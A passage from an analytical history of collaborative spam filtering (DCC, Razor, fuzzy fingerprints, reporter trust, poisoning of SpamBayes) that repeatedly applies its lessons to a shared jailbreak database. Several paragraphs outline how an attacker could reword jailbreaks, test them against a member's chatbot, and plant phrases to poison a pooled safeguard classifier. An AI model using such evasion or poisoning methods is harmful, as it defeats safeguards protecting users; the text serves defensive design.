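The average score is also a poor guide to how much spam a network would stop, because a network can hold many copies of a campaign and a new copy has to match only a few of them. If each comparison independently has a 30% chance of success, a new copy has a 97% chance of matching at least one of ten stored copies. Sarafijanovic and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of a match. They concluded that heavy alteration would not completely prevent detection, but that many more messages would be delivered before the database held enough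 copies.

Their results for legitimate mail were worse. They compared 50 legitimate messages with a database of 100 unrelated ones, half spam and half legitimate. At the threshold of 54, about 2% of the comparisons matched when they left out the headers and 7.5% when they included them. The coin-toss calculation had predicted one match in 135 billion. Even at 2%, a legitimate message would match about 20,000 of a million stored fingerprints.

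The calculation fails because messages in the same language use the same common letter groups, which fill the same counters. A follow-up paper, *Resolving FP-TP Conflict in Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection* (Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec, 2008), put the typical score for two unrelated texts in one language at about 30, above Nilsimsa's original threshold of 24. Some pairs of legitimate messages score much higher because they quote each other or discuss the same news.

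It is unclear why Damiani and colleagues found no false positives. Sarafijanovic and colleagues could not obtain the earlier team's code or mail collections, and acknowledged that one of the two experiments might contain a bug. The teams may also have computed slightly different fingerprints. Damiani and colleagues' version divides each counter by its average over a large collection of mail, which should reduce the effect of common letter groups, but the later team's summary of the method does not mention this step. Still, it is hard to recommend a filter that fails on one realistic collection of mail just because it did well on another.

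Raising the threshold from 54 to 90 cut accidental matches by almost a factor of ten, but it still left too many for practical use and made the fingerprints easier to defeat with random text.

### Many fingerprints from random positions

Sarafijanovic and colleagues kept Nilsimsa but applied it to short samples of a message. Their software takes 60-character samples, starting the first at a random point within the first 30 characters. Each later sample starts a random 31 to 60 characters after the start of the previous one, until the end of the message. A message of 3,000 characters gives about 65 samples, each with its own fingerprint. The similarity score for two messages is the highest score between any sample from one and any sample from the other.

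Random text added to the end of a message now produces extra fingerprints but does not change the advertisement's own fingerprints. In the follow-up experiments, every pair of copies from the same campaign matched at a threshold of 90, even when the random text was eight times as long as the original message.

Sarafijanovic and colleagues suggested that random positions might also make aimed additions harder, because the spammer can't predict which 60 characters the software will take. They did not test this, only random text at the end of the message, the alteration that short samples are best suited to resist. Random characters scattered through the advertisement would affect many samples, and a single substitution matters more in 60 characters than in 3,000.

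An earlier peer-to-peer network also sampled random positions, but it looked only for exact matches between fingerprints. According to Sarafijanovic and colleagues, even modest alterations to a message would change some bits of its fingerprint and prevent a match. They said the network's designers had reported good results because their tests used unrealistically mild alterations.

The new design still produced accidental matches. Two messages with 65 samples each have more than 4,000 pairs to compare, and any one pair can produce a match. The thresholds had to rise from 54 and 90 to 90 and 124 just to keep accidental matches at about the old level. At 124, two fingerprints match only if they differ in at most four of their 256 bits.

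### Catching spam or sparing legitimate mail

A network that counts similar messages can tolerate accidental matches by requiring more matches before it treats a message as bulk. However, more copies of each spam campaign then arrive before the network flags it.

The follow-up paper showed how large this drawback could be. Without any further remedy, a legitimate message had about a 10% chance of matching each unrelated message in the database. In a database of 100,000 recent messages, each legitimate message would have about 10,000 accidental matches. The network would have to set its threshold for bulk mail above 10,000, so a spammer could deliver at least that many copies of a new message before the network reacted.

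Sarafijanovic and colleagues reduced the accidental matches by discarding the ordinary parts of each message. Before querying the network, the software compares each sample with samples from mail known to be legitimate, deletes any that score above 50 and sends the rest. This removes greetings, formatting code, traces of common email programs and widely forwarded jokes. Because each message has many samples, the advertisement's own fingerprints are likely to remain. If a spam message with a lot of innocent text had only one fingerprint, the same step might delete the only evidence against it.

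In the experiment, the team compared 20 legitimate messages with 40 unrelated ones. None of the 800 comparisons produced a match, while the copies of spam still matched each other as well as before. Zero matches in 800 attempts doesn't prove that the chance is zero, so the team calculated the highest value consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level:

```
1 − 0.025^(1/800) = 0.0046
```

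At this rate, a legitimate message would have about 460 accidental matches instead of 10,000 in the database of 100,000. The network could then set its bulk threshold about 20 times lower, so about one-twentieth as many copies of a spam message would get through before reaching the threshold.

The formula assumes that the 800 comparisons are independent, but they involved only 20 legitimate messages. Some kinds of legitimate mail, such as a reply that quotes a popular article, probably match far more often than average, and 20 messages could easily include none of them. The method also can't judge a message if it deletes every sample, which could happen with very short messages or spam that consists of a picture.

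A spammer who finds an alteration that works better than random text could undo much of the improvement. If only one in ten copies of a campaign matches another, about ten times as many copies have to arrive before the count reaches the threshold.

The same trade-off applies to a jailbreak pool that uses fuzzy fingerprints. Its operators would need to measure accidental matches on real traffic, since prompts also share a language, common phrases and popular templates.

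### Fingerprints based on words

Other researchers kept exact matching for its speed and tried to make it less fragile. I-Match keeps only the words in a message that appear in a chosen list, called a lexicon, ignores their order and repetition, and hashes the result into a fingerprint. Words outside the lexicon have no effect, but the whole fingerprint changes if even one lexicon word is newly added to the message or removed from it entirely.

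*Improved robustness of signature-based near-replica detection via lexicon randomization* (Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector, 2004) added more lexicons, each a copy of the original with some words deleted at random. The software computes a fingerprint with each lexicon, and two messages match if any of their fingerprints agree. If a spammer adds a word that one lexicon lacks, the fingerprint from that lexicon stays the same.

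A simple model shows how far this can help. Suppose there are ten extra lexicons, each lacking a random 30% of the words. If the spammer changes c words from the original lexicon, a given extra lexicon lacks all of them with probability 0.3 to the power c. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (1 − 0.3^c)^10:

| Lexicon words changed | Chance that a fingerprint still matches |
|---:|---:|
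| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 2% |

The method works well against a few stray words and poorly against a thorough rewrite. To catch more rewrites, a network could use more lexicons, which would mean storing more fingerprints, or delete more words from each lexicon, which would make each fingerprint depend on less of the message. In Kolcz and colleagues' experiments on large collections of web pages and spam, the method found up to 40–60% more of the duplicates than ordinary I-Match did. This gain is relative, so a system that had found half the duplicates would now find up to 70–80%. In a paper on spam filtering, Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector (2004) found that grouping words with similar patterns of use also made the fingerprints more stable.

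Attackers try to split a campaign into as many different fingerprints as possible. To counter this, Kolcz and Chowdhury (2007) used the context in which words occur to decide which parts of a message should affect its fingerprint. This made such attacks almost 100 times as difficult in some cases.

Tibeica and Toma (2012), at the security company Bitdefender, later combined word-based fingerprints with approximate matching in *Automatically detecting spam at the cloud level using text fingerprints*. Their software hashes each word and keeps one character of the result, so "High end designer watch and handbag replica sale" becomes "I171Z5Kr". If a spammer replaces "designer" with another word, usually only the third character changes. The software compares two fingerprints by edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

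Tibeica and Toma trained this filter on 865,000 spam messages that arrived over 15 hours, then found no false positives among 500,000 legitimate messages and newsletters. This was a much larger test of legitimate mail than in either Nilsimsa study, though it used the company's own mail collection. The spam was ordinary traffic, so the test doesn't show how the filter would perform against someone trying to defeat it specifically.

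### Multiplicity and cross-class collision

Cloudmark, the company behind the later versions of Razor, judged its fingerprinting algorithms by two properties defined in its paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*. Multiplicity is the number of altered versions of one spam message that a single fingerprint covers. Cross-class collision is the overlap between the fingerprints of spam and those of legitimate mail.

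Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 versions of one advertisement. A cryptographic hash produces 1,000 fingerprints, so users have to report every version separately. An ideal algorithm produces one fingerprint, so a report about any version helps block them all. If a real algorithm produces 20, each covers 50 versions on average. To estimate this coverage, Cloudmark's staff sorted spam by hand into groups that seemed to come from the same original.

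An algorithm can achieve high multiplicity by ignoring most of the message. Cloudmark's example is a fingerprint made only from the server a message came from. It would cover every version of every spam message from that server, but also all the legitimate mail. Under Cloudmark's system such fingerprints become contested, meaning the network gives no verdict on them, so they don't stop spam either. Too many collisions therefore lead to missed spam as well as false positives.

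Legitimate mail is private and hard to collect, so Cloudmark also measured how often one fingerprint matched several unrelated spam campaigns. An algorithm that gives unrelated campaigns the same fingerprint will probably also give some legitimate messages the same fingerprint as spam.

The same two measurements would be useful for a jailbreak pool. A fingerprint should match many rewordings of a jailbreak but not a chemistry student's question or a novelist's request for a scene about a poisoning. The first measurement means little without the second, because a filter that blocks every prompt also catches every rewording.

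Cloudmark ran several algorithms at once and chose ones that worked in different ways, so an alteration that defeated one would not necessarily defeat the others. Razor's open-source software contained two of them, so the rest could still detect messages from a spammer who had studied only that software.

### What an attacker can learn by testing

Most of these experiments altered messages at random, and newer methods cope with random changes much better. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to give altered copies of a text similar embeddings. The researchers inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped characters, words, sentences and paragraphs in Wikipedia texts in 41 languages, then measured how often each method ranked the original first. RETSim did so in 97.7% of cases. MinHash and SimHash, two older methods based on short sequences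 of words or characters, did so in about 54% and 55%, and performed especially badly when individual characters changed. In English, RETSim's performance dropped noticeably only after about 40% of the text had changed.

Such figures apply to an attacker who sends whatever the software produces. An attacker who can test messages first will discard the versions that match. If a fingerprint recognises 99% of altered copies, about one in 100 escapes, so a spammer who wants 10,000 escaping versions needs to generate and test about a million, which a computer can do easily. The versions must also differ enough from each other that a report about one doesn't block the rest. Checking this takes more comparisons but no more information.

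With a public algorithm, the spammer can do all of this privately, so the network receives no queries that could warn it. The spammer can also calculate which characters will change which bits, and choose additions accordingly. Random sampling makes the outcome less certain, but the spammer can run the sampling many times and keep the versions that rarely match.

A spammer can exploit an open catalogue without understanding the algorithm. Any Cloudmark client can check whether the catalogue lists a message, so a spammer can alter an old advertisement until it no longer matches. The spammer can also send a few copies of a new message and time how long the network takes to list it, which shows how quickly the rest of the campaign has to go out. A network's operators could look for clients that check many slightly different messages, though a spammer could spread the queries over many accounts.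 In DCC an ordinary query also counts as a report, so each test adds to the message's total.

Even if a jailbreak pool restricted its database to member companies and kept its algorithm secret, an attacker could type a reworded jailbreak into a member's public chatbot and see whether it gets an answer. This is slower than testing on one's own computer, and the company can record the attempts and close the account. But a successful test gives the attacker the harmful answer immediately, whereas a spammer who finds a version that escapes the filter still has to send it.

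Some spammers tried to influence the catalogue as well as consult it. Cloudmark reported that attackers who gave false feedback most often tried to get a mailing marked as legitimate before sending it to the public.

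## 2001 to 2009: false reports and the scoring of reporters

A false report can get wanted mail blocked or spam let through. DCC accepts everybody's counts without trying to find out who is lying, while Razor scores each reporter and gives no weight to reports from people who have not yet earned a trusted score.

### DCC's case for tolerating false counts

DCC servers usually accept counts from anyone, including people who may exaggerate. The current manual, Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (2024), mentions both the angry user who claims a million recipients and someone who subscribes a spam trap to respectable mailing lists, so that every post gets a count of MANY. DCC's developers consider neither a problem. A post to a large mailing list is bulk mail anyway, and honest counts would soon have shown that. Subscribers have to whitelist the list whether or not anybody lies about it, and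 once they have, their software doesn't query the server about the list's posts.

Private messages are safe from false reports because anyone filing one needs the text to compute the fingerprint. An older edition of the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse manual called it unreasonable to worry about reports from third parties "unless you give them copies".

DCC's counts also only go up. Members can report that a message is bulk but not that it isn't, so a spammer cannot clear an advertisement by filing a report. The closest alternative would be to forge a server's reply to a mail system that has just asked about the advertisement. DCC servers prevent this by signing each reply, and for anonymous members the signature uses unpredictable bits from the member's own query.

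The argument is weakest for mail that goes to several people but too few for it to seem like bulk mail. Suppose a clinic emails the same appointment reminder to five patients a day, and the fuzzy fingerprint ignores the names and dates. Without false reports, the count stays low, so patients have no reason to whitelist the clinic. If one annoyed patient reports a reminder as MANY, later patients whose mail systems reject mail at that count won't get theirs. The manual acknowledges that false data could inflate the count for mail that two or more people have received. It then repeats that users must whitelist all legitimate bulk mail, but the reminders didn't look like bulk mail before the false report.

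Whitelisting also has to happen before the mail arrives. A blogger at dnsbl.com objected to the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) because people who don't know in advance which bulk mail they'll want are going to lose some of it. The blogger quoted Vernon Schryver, DCC's developer, as saying that false positives "speak to a misuse or misunderstanding" of the system. The DCC FAQ gives a similar answer to users who ask how to stop false positives: "You are probably not seeing false positives." This is correct under DCC's narrow definition of a false positive, but users can still miss newsletters they wanted.

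Many mail systems avoided the problem by not blocking messages on a DCC match alone. SpamAssassin, for example, marks a message as spam at 5 points by default, and an early list of its default scores gave a DCC match 1.4 or 2.2 points, depending on which other tests were running. With those scores, a false count could get a message blocked only if other tests also added points.

DCC's defence, the whitelist, would be hard to copy in a jailbreak pool. Whitelists work for mail because wanted bulk mail keeps coming from the same senders. A company can't list in advance the harmless prompts its customers will write. It could exempt particular customers, such as a laboratory it has vetted, but its other customers would still depend on the pool's entries being right.

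### How Razor decides whom to believe

Razor labels messages as spam, so it can't ignore a false report in the same way. Its second version requires reporters to identify themselves and log in. Their reports go to nomination servers, where software called the Trust Evaluation System checks them. Only fingerprints that pass this check reach the catalogue servers that members query.

Each fingerprint has a confidence value between −100 (legitimate) and 100 (spam), which depends on how many trusted people have reported it and how trusted each of them is. A revocation, or "not spam" report, moves the value towards −100. Revocations by trusted users can lower a catalogued fingerprint's confidence below the threshold, and the system then removes it from the catalogue at once.

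Prakash told Haskins that the first trusted reporters were himself, some early Razor users and people at Cloudmark. Everyone else starts with a trust score of zero. When the trusted reporters reach a consensus on a fingerprint, the system selects a few people who reported it and adds a point to their scores. It also selects people who disagreed with the consensus and takes away one or more points, a penalty that Cloudmark describes as harsher than the reward. Newcomers who keep agreeing with the trusted group eventually join it, and their reports then help decide which later newcomers to trust.

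A spammer who wants to clear an advertisement therefore has to spend a long time reporting other people's spam correctly. Even then, one trusted account can do little against a majority that disagrees, and the account loses its trust once the spammer uses it this way. Opening thousands of new accounts doesn't help, because they all start with no trust. The defence should become stronger as more honest people join, since the spammer has to outvote more of them.

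O'Donnell and Prakash, in *Applying Collaborative Anti-Spam Techniques to the Anti-Virus Problem*, explain that Cloudmark also treated a spam trap exactly like a person who reports a lot of mail. If someone subscribes a trap to a respectable mailing list, the trap's reports will conflict with those of trusted subscribers, and the trap should lose trust. In DCC, a single copy of a message sent to that trap raises the message's count to MANY, and subscribers who want the mail cannot lower it.

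But the system rewards agreement. If the founders had all considered every marketing newsletter to be spam, people who shared this view would have gained trust, and people who revoked newsletters would have lost it. Cloudmark argues that a large community resists the biases of a small group of experts, but the people who succeeded the experts in this community became trusted by agreeing with them.

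The figures for how well this worked come from Cloudmark itself. In 2005 Prakash said that the free Razor software was about 90% accurate and that Cloudmark's commercial products, which used more fingerprinting algorithms, were at least 98% accurate. He also said that one of those products had no false positives in four consecutive tests by *PC Magazine*. Cloudmark has also claimed that the network can correct a mistake within seconds and that it filters mail for about 180 million people.

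Cloudmark's definition of the false positive rate makes the rate look low. The company divides the number of legitimate messages that users unblock by the number of all messages checked, including spam. If a filter checks 800 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones and wrongly blocks two legitimate messages, it has blocked 1% of the legitimate mail. Cloudmark's rate would be 0.2% if the recipients unblocked both messages, and zero if neither recipient looked in the spam folder.

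### Contested fingerprints

Soon after the Trust Evaluation System went into service, Cloudmark noticed that the confidence of certain fingerprints kept rising above the threshold and falling back below it. Most of them belonged to newsletters and mass mailings that some trusted users wanted and others did not, so more reports could not settle whether the mailings were spam.

Cloudmark therefore programmed the system to recognise this pattern and mark the fingerprint as contested. When a member's software looks up a contested fingerprint, the network returns a result showing that users disagree, and the member has to decide by other means, such as a personal whitelist. DCC also leaves the judgement to the recipient, but its users have to whitelist all the bulk mail they want, while Razor users only have to deal with mail about which trusted people disagree. Cloudmark says there is very little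 such mail.

When spam and legitimate mail happen to share a fingerprint, it becomes contested in the same way, because some trusted users report it and others revoke it.

This safeguard depends on trusted people disagreeing, but the penalties discourage them from doing so. If a newsletter has 50 trusted subscribers and 5,000 trusted people who never asked for it, the system could treat the 50 as users who are often wrong and penalise them instead of marking the fingerprint as contested. Cloudmark has not published its rule for telling genuine disagreement from repeated error. It says its published confidence formula is a simplified version of the one it uses, which it altered to make attacks harder.

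A jailbreak pool would have its own source of honest disagreement, since a prompt that defeats one company's model may fail on another's. If a company tests an entry and its model refuses, that doesn't show the contributor lied. If the pool scored contributors by agreement, it would penalise whoever had the most unusual model. The pool could avoid this by marking such entries as contested or recording which models they work on. With only a handful of members, it would also have too few reports to look for the statistical patterns that Cloudmark relied on.

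### A published algorithm

Cloudmark kept the details private, so outsiders could not check how much protection its scores gave. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a complete algorithm of the same general kind and tests it on reports from a large email provider. The fingerprints were generated using I-Match with randomised lexicons, the word-based method that Kolcz had helped develop.

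Every user has a trust score from 0 to 1, and the system counts a user as trusted if the score exceeds a threshold, θtrust. Three formulas do the work:

```
spam score of a fingerprint = sum of the trust of all trusted users who reported it
after a reward:    new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)
after a penalty:   new trust = old trust − β × old trust
```

The system labels a fingerprint as spam when its score exceeds a second threshold, θspam. It then rewards some of the first people who reported the message, but each user can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day. The system applies a penalty when somebody reports a message as "not spam" after it has been labelled spam, with no daily limit on the number of penalties.

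A reward closes a fraction α of the gap between the user's trust and 1, and a penalty removes a fraction β of the user's trust. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a newcomer's first three rewards raise trust from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and then 0.271. A penalty would then cut it to about 0.03.

The team chose not to let "not spam" reports lower a message's spam score, because such reports are rare and hard to verify. A spammer who has built up trusted accounts therefore can't use them to clear an advertisement, which is what Cloudmark's attackers most often tried to do, but honest users can't clear a newsletter either.

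The algorithm also has no penalty for falsely reporting a message as spam, so somebody who reports every message may never lose any trust. Zheleva and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it would merely annoy the operators, since it would not help a spammer deliver spam. They were right about spammers, but false reports could help an attacker who wants to stop a competitor's newsletter or, as Hall had feared, a political message.

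### How long an attacker has to wait

A newcomer who earns n rewards and no penalties has a trust of 1 − (1 − α)^n. Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for n gives the shortest time in which an attacker can become trusted:

```
n ≥ log(1 − θtrust) / log(1 − α)
```

With α = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the result is 21.9, so the newcomer needs 22 rewarded days. If β is 0.9, a single penalty then cuts the account's trust from about 0.90 to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 rewarded days to recover.

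The team's experiment on real reports used much looser settings, with α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3. The formula then gives one day, although the printed algorithm requires trust strictly above the threshold, which would make it two days. An account that has just lost half its trust can become trusted again with one more reward.

The attacker also needs enough accounts. In this experiment θspam was 0.2% of the number of trusted users. The trusted group grew to 2,558 people, so a message counted as spam once its score passed 5.1. Eighteen accounts that have just reached a trust of 0.3 can together pass that score, since 18 × 0.3 = 5.4. If each account earns a second reward and reaches 0.51, 11 are enough.

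The experiment rewarded only the first person to report each new spam message, so 18 accounts can earn those rewards only by being first to report 18 different messages that trusted users later confirm. A spammer can be first by reporting spam he sent himself. Zheleva and colleagues pointed this out and suggested rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead. The spammer would still have to sacrifice 18 campaigns, each large enough to reach several trusted users who bother to report it. Outsiders also can't see their own trust scores or the thresholds.

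Once the 18 accounts are trusted, they can get one mailing after another labelled as spam without losing that trust. Honest users who mark the mailings as "not spam" are penalised. A founding member with a trust of 1 who does so for two of these newsletters drops to 0.25 and is no longer trusted. The team recognised this danger and proposed penalising "not spam" reports only for a limited time after the system labels a message as spam. Personal whitelists would also let subscribers keep receiving the newsletters.

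### What the trusted users caught

Each day, the provider's users sent about 1.5 million spam reports, covering about 6,800 different fingerprints, and 30,000 "not spam" reports. All the spam reports were about messages the provider's existing filter had missed. About 800 of the fingerprints each day were clearly spam, and the team used these to measure success.

They started with people who had reported a message from the largest spam campaign on a given day, had a clean record and reported promptly. They then ran the algorithm over 20 days of stored reports, and one group grew from 2,089 trusted users to 2,558. Without newcomers, a group would have faded, because few people report spam every day and the founders' share of all reports tended to fall.

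The measure of success was coverage, the share of spam fingerprints that at least one trusted user reported on a given day. Groups like this one covered 13% on average. Combining the groups from 20 different starting days gave 34,803 trusted users and raised coverage to 43.8%. Most of the improvement came from starting with more people, since the combined groups already covered 40.8% before the algorithm admitted anyone new.

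Both figures assume that one report from one trusted user is enough to block a message, so a single account could also get any newsletter blocked. The 43.8% figure therefore applies to a system with almost no protection against a dishonest member. The team considered it more realistic to require several reports, but found that coverage then dropped significantly. For a group of 34,803, the 0.2% rule would require 70 reports from fully trusted users.

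Trusted users reported sooner, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. For over a third of the fingerprints that both groups received, the trusted users' average report came at least a day earlier. Part of this advantage came from how the team had selected the founders, since promptness was one of the criteria.

The experiment could not show how much legitimate mail the system would block. The provider had labelled some messages as spam but none as legitimate, so the other 6,000 or so fingerprints a day might have been spam, newsletters or a mixture. Zheleva and colleagues wrote that they set θspam to keep the chance of marking a legitimate fingerprint as spam below 1%, but didn't explain how they estimated that chance. If all 6,000 were legitimate, a 1% rate would mean about 60 wrongly blocked mailings a day.

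### Simulated attackers and real ones

The algorithm rarely penalised anyone in the stored reports, as expected, since the reports predated the system and nobody had been trying to deceive it. To see what attackers might do, the team simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users sent half of each day's reports. They reported spam correctly 30% of the time, to build up trust, and called it "not spam" the other 70%. Honest users were right 80% of the time. The trust threshold was 0.9.

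In each cell of the table below, the first number is the share of the trusted group that was malicious, and the second is the share of all honest users who were trusted:

| α | Rewarded days needed | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 22 | 2% / 99% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 13% / 100% | 5% / 95% | 4% / 93% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14% / 100% | 10% / 97% | 8% / 96% |

When rewards were large and penalties small, the scores barely reduced the share of malicious users, from 15% of all users to 14% of the trusted group. Small rewards and large penalties kept the attackers out but also excluded about a fifth of the honest users.

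The table's exact percentages are hard to reconcile with the behaviour the paper describes. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, one mistake sends a user back almost to zero, and recovery takes 21 correct reports in a row. An honest user who is right 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting the next 21 right, yet the table puts 78% of honest users in the trusted group. The simulation probably worked differently from its description, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

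Attackers who always reported correctly joined the trusted group under any settings. When they held 15% of the accounts, they made up less than 20% of the group, because their scores no longer differed from those of honest users. They gain nothing until they misbehave, but they can do harm just by stopping their reports. If 2,558 attackers joined 2,558 honest trusted users and then stopped reporting, the 0.2% rule would double the score needed to block a message, and blocking it would take 11 fully trusted honest users instead of six.

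Real attackers did cast false votes in large numbers. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers over its Hotmail service, alleging that they had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). A year later Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using automated programs to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. Their detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

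The 2009 simulation did not cover hijacked accounts. A new account has to spend 22 days earning trust, but a stolen one may already have trust that its owner earned over years. Zheleva and colleagues' algorithm doesn't let "not spam" reports clear a message, so it would at least have ignored such reports from stolen accounts. However, it would also have ignored every honest correction.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four more large campaigns in which attackers reported spam to Gmail as "not spam", all between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked at Google on preventing abuse, advised limiting how many examples any one user can contribute to a filter's training. He also warned against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly, because attackers will use any such mechanism against innocent people. By then, antivirus companies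 that shared verdicts on files had also had trouble with false verdicts.

### Poisoning a filter that learns

The attacks described so far all involve false reports about whether a message is spam, but a filter that learns from examples can also learn to misclassify messages when every label is true.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a message to label the message legitimate, spam or unsure. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail its staff receive.

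The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The staff correctly mark them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam. Before some adjustments for rare words, the score is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and legitimate mail. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 100 that contain both of these words:

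| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A common one | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| A rarer one | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

A hundred messages barely affect a common word, but they turn a rarer one into strong evidence of spam. Most words in a dictionary are rare, so a small number of messages can spoil many of them.

Nelson and colleagues tried this with an English dictionary of about 98,600 words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussions, which included slang and misspellings. The Usenet list worked better. When 101 attack messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate, most users would be better off switching the filter off, which would let the spam through.

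The 1% figure understates the scale of the attack because each message was very long. At 2%, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A limit on message length would force the attacker to send many more messages, though the attacker could also choose the words more carefully.

A more selective version of the attack aims to block one expected message. In the researchers' example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees. They tested this on 20 target messages, with an inbox of 5,000 messages. Using 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper says 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its classification in 60% of cases.

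Reporter scores don't protect against either version, because the people who report the attack messages are honest and a system like Razor's would reward them for their reports. The attack would do little harm to Razor itself, since a fingerprint of a message full of dictionary words matches only similar messages. It harms filters that generalise from the words in one message to other messages. A safeguard classifier trained on pooled jailbreaks also generalises, so an attacker could plant harmless phrases in a real jailbreak for the classifier to learn, and an honest contributor could pass that jailbreak on.

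Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message's effect before letting the filter learn from it. Their software trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compares how well the two versions classify 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if training on it worsens the results too much. In a preliminary test, every dictionary message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam never caused more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught all the dictionary messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

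They also tried adjusting the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" after each round of training. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox.

Testing each message did not work against the attack on a single expected email. The contractor's spam does no visible harm to the 50 test messages, because none of them is the rival's bid. Bursztein recommended a related precaution for large filters, a fixed collection of attacks and normal content that each new version must classify correctly before release. It too can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail that somebody thought to include.

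## 1998 to 2026: why members contributed and what became of the spam networks

A shared database needs members to add entries as well as look them up. In DCC, one request did both, while Razor relied on people taking the trouble to report spam they had already received.

### Why a DCC query is also a report

Members of the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) contribute by default. To query the server without reporting, a member has to turn on an option called -Q. The option has a legitimate use for mail that another DCC client has already reported, because a second report would count the same copy twice. In Rhyolite Software's *dccproc(8)*, the manual for one of the client programs, DCC's developers tell users to avoid -Q otherwise, since DCC "works only because almost no DCC installations use -Q".

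When fewer members report spam, more copies arrive before it is blocked. As a rough example, suppose members block a message once it has been reported 100 times. If every member reports it, 100 copies arrive before the block begins. If only one in ten does, about 1,000 arrive first. At the lower reporting rate, a spammer who splits a list of a million addresses among different versions of a message, as Hall proposed, needs about 1,000 versions instead of 10,000 to get every copy through.

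The free 2005 licence of the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) requires members to contribute, excluding any private network that uses DCC's data "but does not provide corresponding data to other users". It also excludes companies that sell spam filtering to others, though an internet provider that filters its own customers' mail still qualifies. Companies that don't qualify can buy a commercial licence from Rhyolite Software. The commercial version adds a reputation for each sending address, based on the percentage of its messages that went to at least ten recipients.

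Sites that handle more than 100,000 messages a day are supposed to contribute a server as well. At 100,000 messages a day, queries to a public server use about 10 MB of traffic. DCC's FAQ estimates that a server exchanges about 3 GB a day with its neighbours, or 300 times as much. A site would therefore have to handle about 30 million messages a day before running its own server reduced its traffic. The rule makes large sites carry part of the network's load, but running a server also gives them more control over what they disclose.

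The public servers enforce this rule loosely. They ignore requests beyond about 240,000 a day from one client, so a site that handles 200,000 messages could break the rule without reaching the limit. They also slow down anonymous clients, which have no ID and password from the server's operator. Rhyolite Software's *dccd(8)*, the server manual, describes how long such a client waits for each answer:

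```
wait = base delay × (1 + recent anonymous requests from nearby addresses / inflation value)
```

The default base delay is 50 milliseconds with no inflation, which is too short to notice in email delivery. But if an operator sets the inflation value to 1,000, a group of addresses with 9,000 recent requests waits half a second for each answer. DCC's software uses whichever server responds fastest, so the delay also steers heavy anonymous users towards other servers. By default, a server answers at most 50 requests a second from one anonymous address, compared with 400 from a known client.

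These measures discourage heavy anonymous use without ending it. DCC benefits from keeping small anonymous members, because their queries are reports too.

### Volunteers' reports in Cloudmark's products

Cloudmark used reports from Razor's volunteers in products it sold. When Haskins asked Prakash in 2005 whether people were right to complain about this, Prakash did not dispute that the company used the data. Cloudmark's products for consumers and for Microsoft Exchange mail servers drew on the same network as Razor. Its products for internet providers and large companies used different classifiers, which it trained on Razor's database.

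He argued in defence that reports from paying customers went "into the same funnel" as those from Razor users, through the same trust system, so both groups got better filtering than either would have had alone. He acknowledged that users had feared the free software would disappear or become entirely commercial, but said that Cloudmark had answered those fears with a major release almost every quarter and that Razor was gaining hundreds of users a day.

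The reply shows that volunteers got something in return, but not an equal share. They helped supply the data for both the free software and the commercial products, but the free software was less accurate. The steady growth suggests that most users either accepted this arrangement or didn't know about it.

A jailbreak pool could face the same complaint if one member trained a safeguard classifier on everybody's contributions and then sold it. DCC's licence addresses this in advance by requiring sellers to buy a separate licence, while Razor's users had to rely on Cloudmark's goodwill.

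### Guessing what somebody received

Members of these networks also gave away some information about their mail, because anyone who guessed the text of a message could look up its fingerprint.

Suppose a payroll company emails Anna and each of her colleagues the same short letter, changing only the name and the salary. A colleague can then write out Anna's letter with each of 100,000 possible salaries and look up all the fingerprints. If Anna's mail system reported the letter, only the version with her true salary will have a count. At 50 requests a second, the lookups take 33 minutes and stay within the daily limit. With the query-only option, they don't raise the counts. The attack fails if the letter also contains something the colleague can't guess, such as a long reference number.

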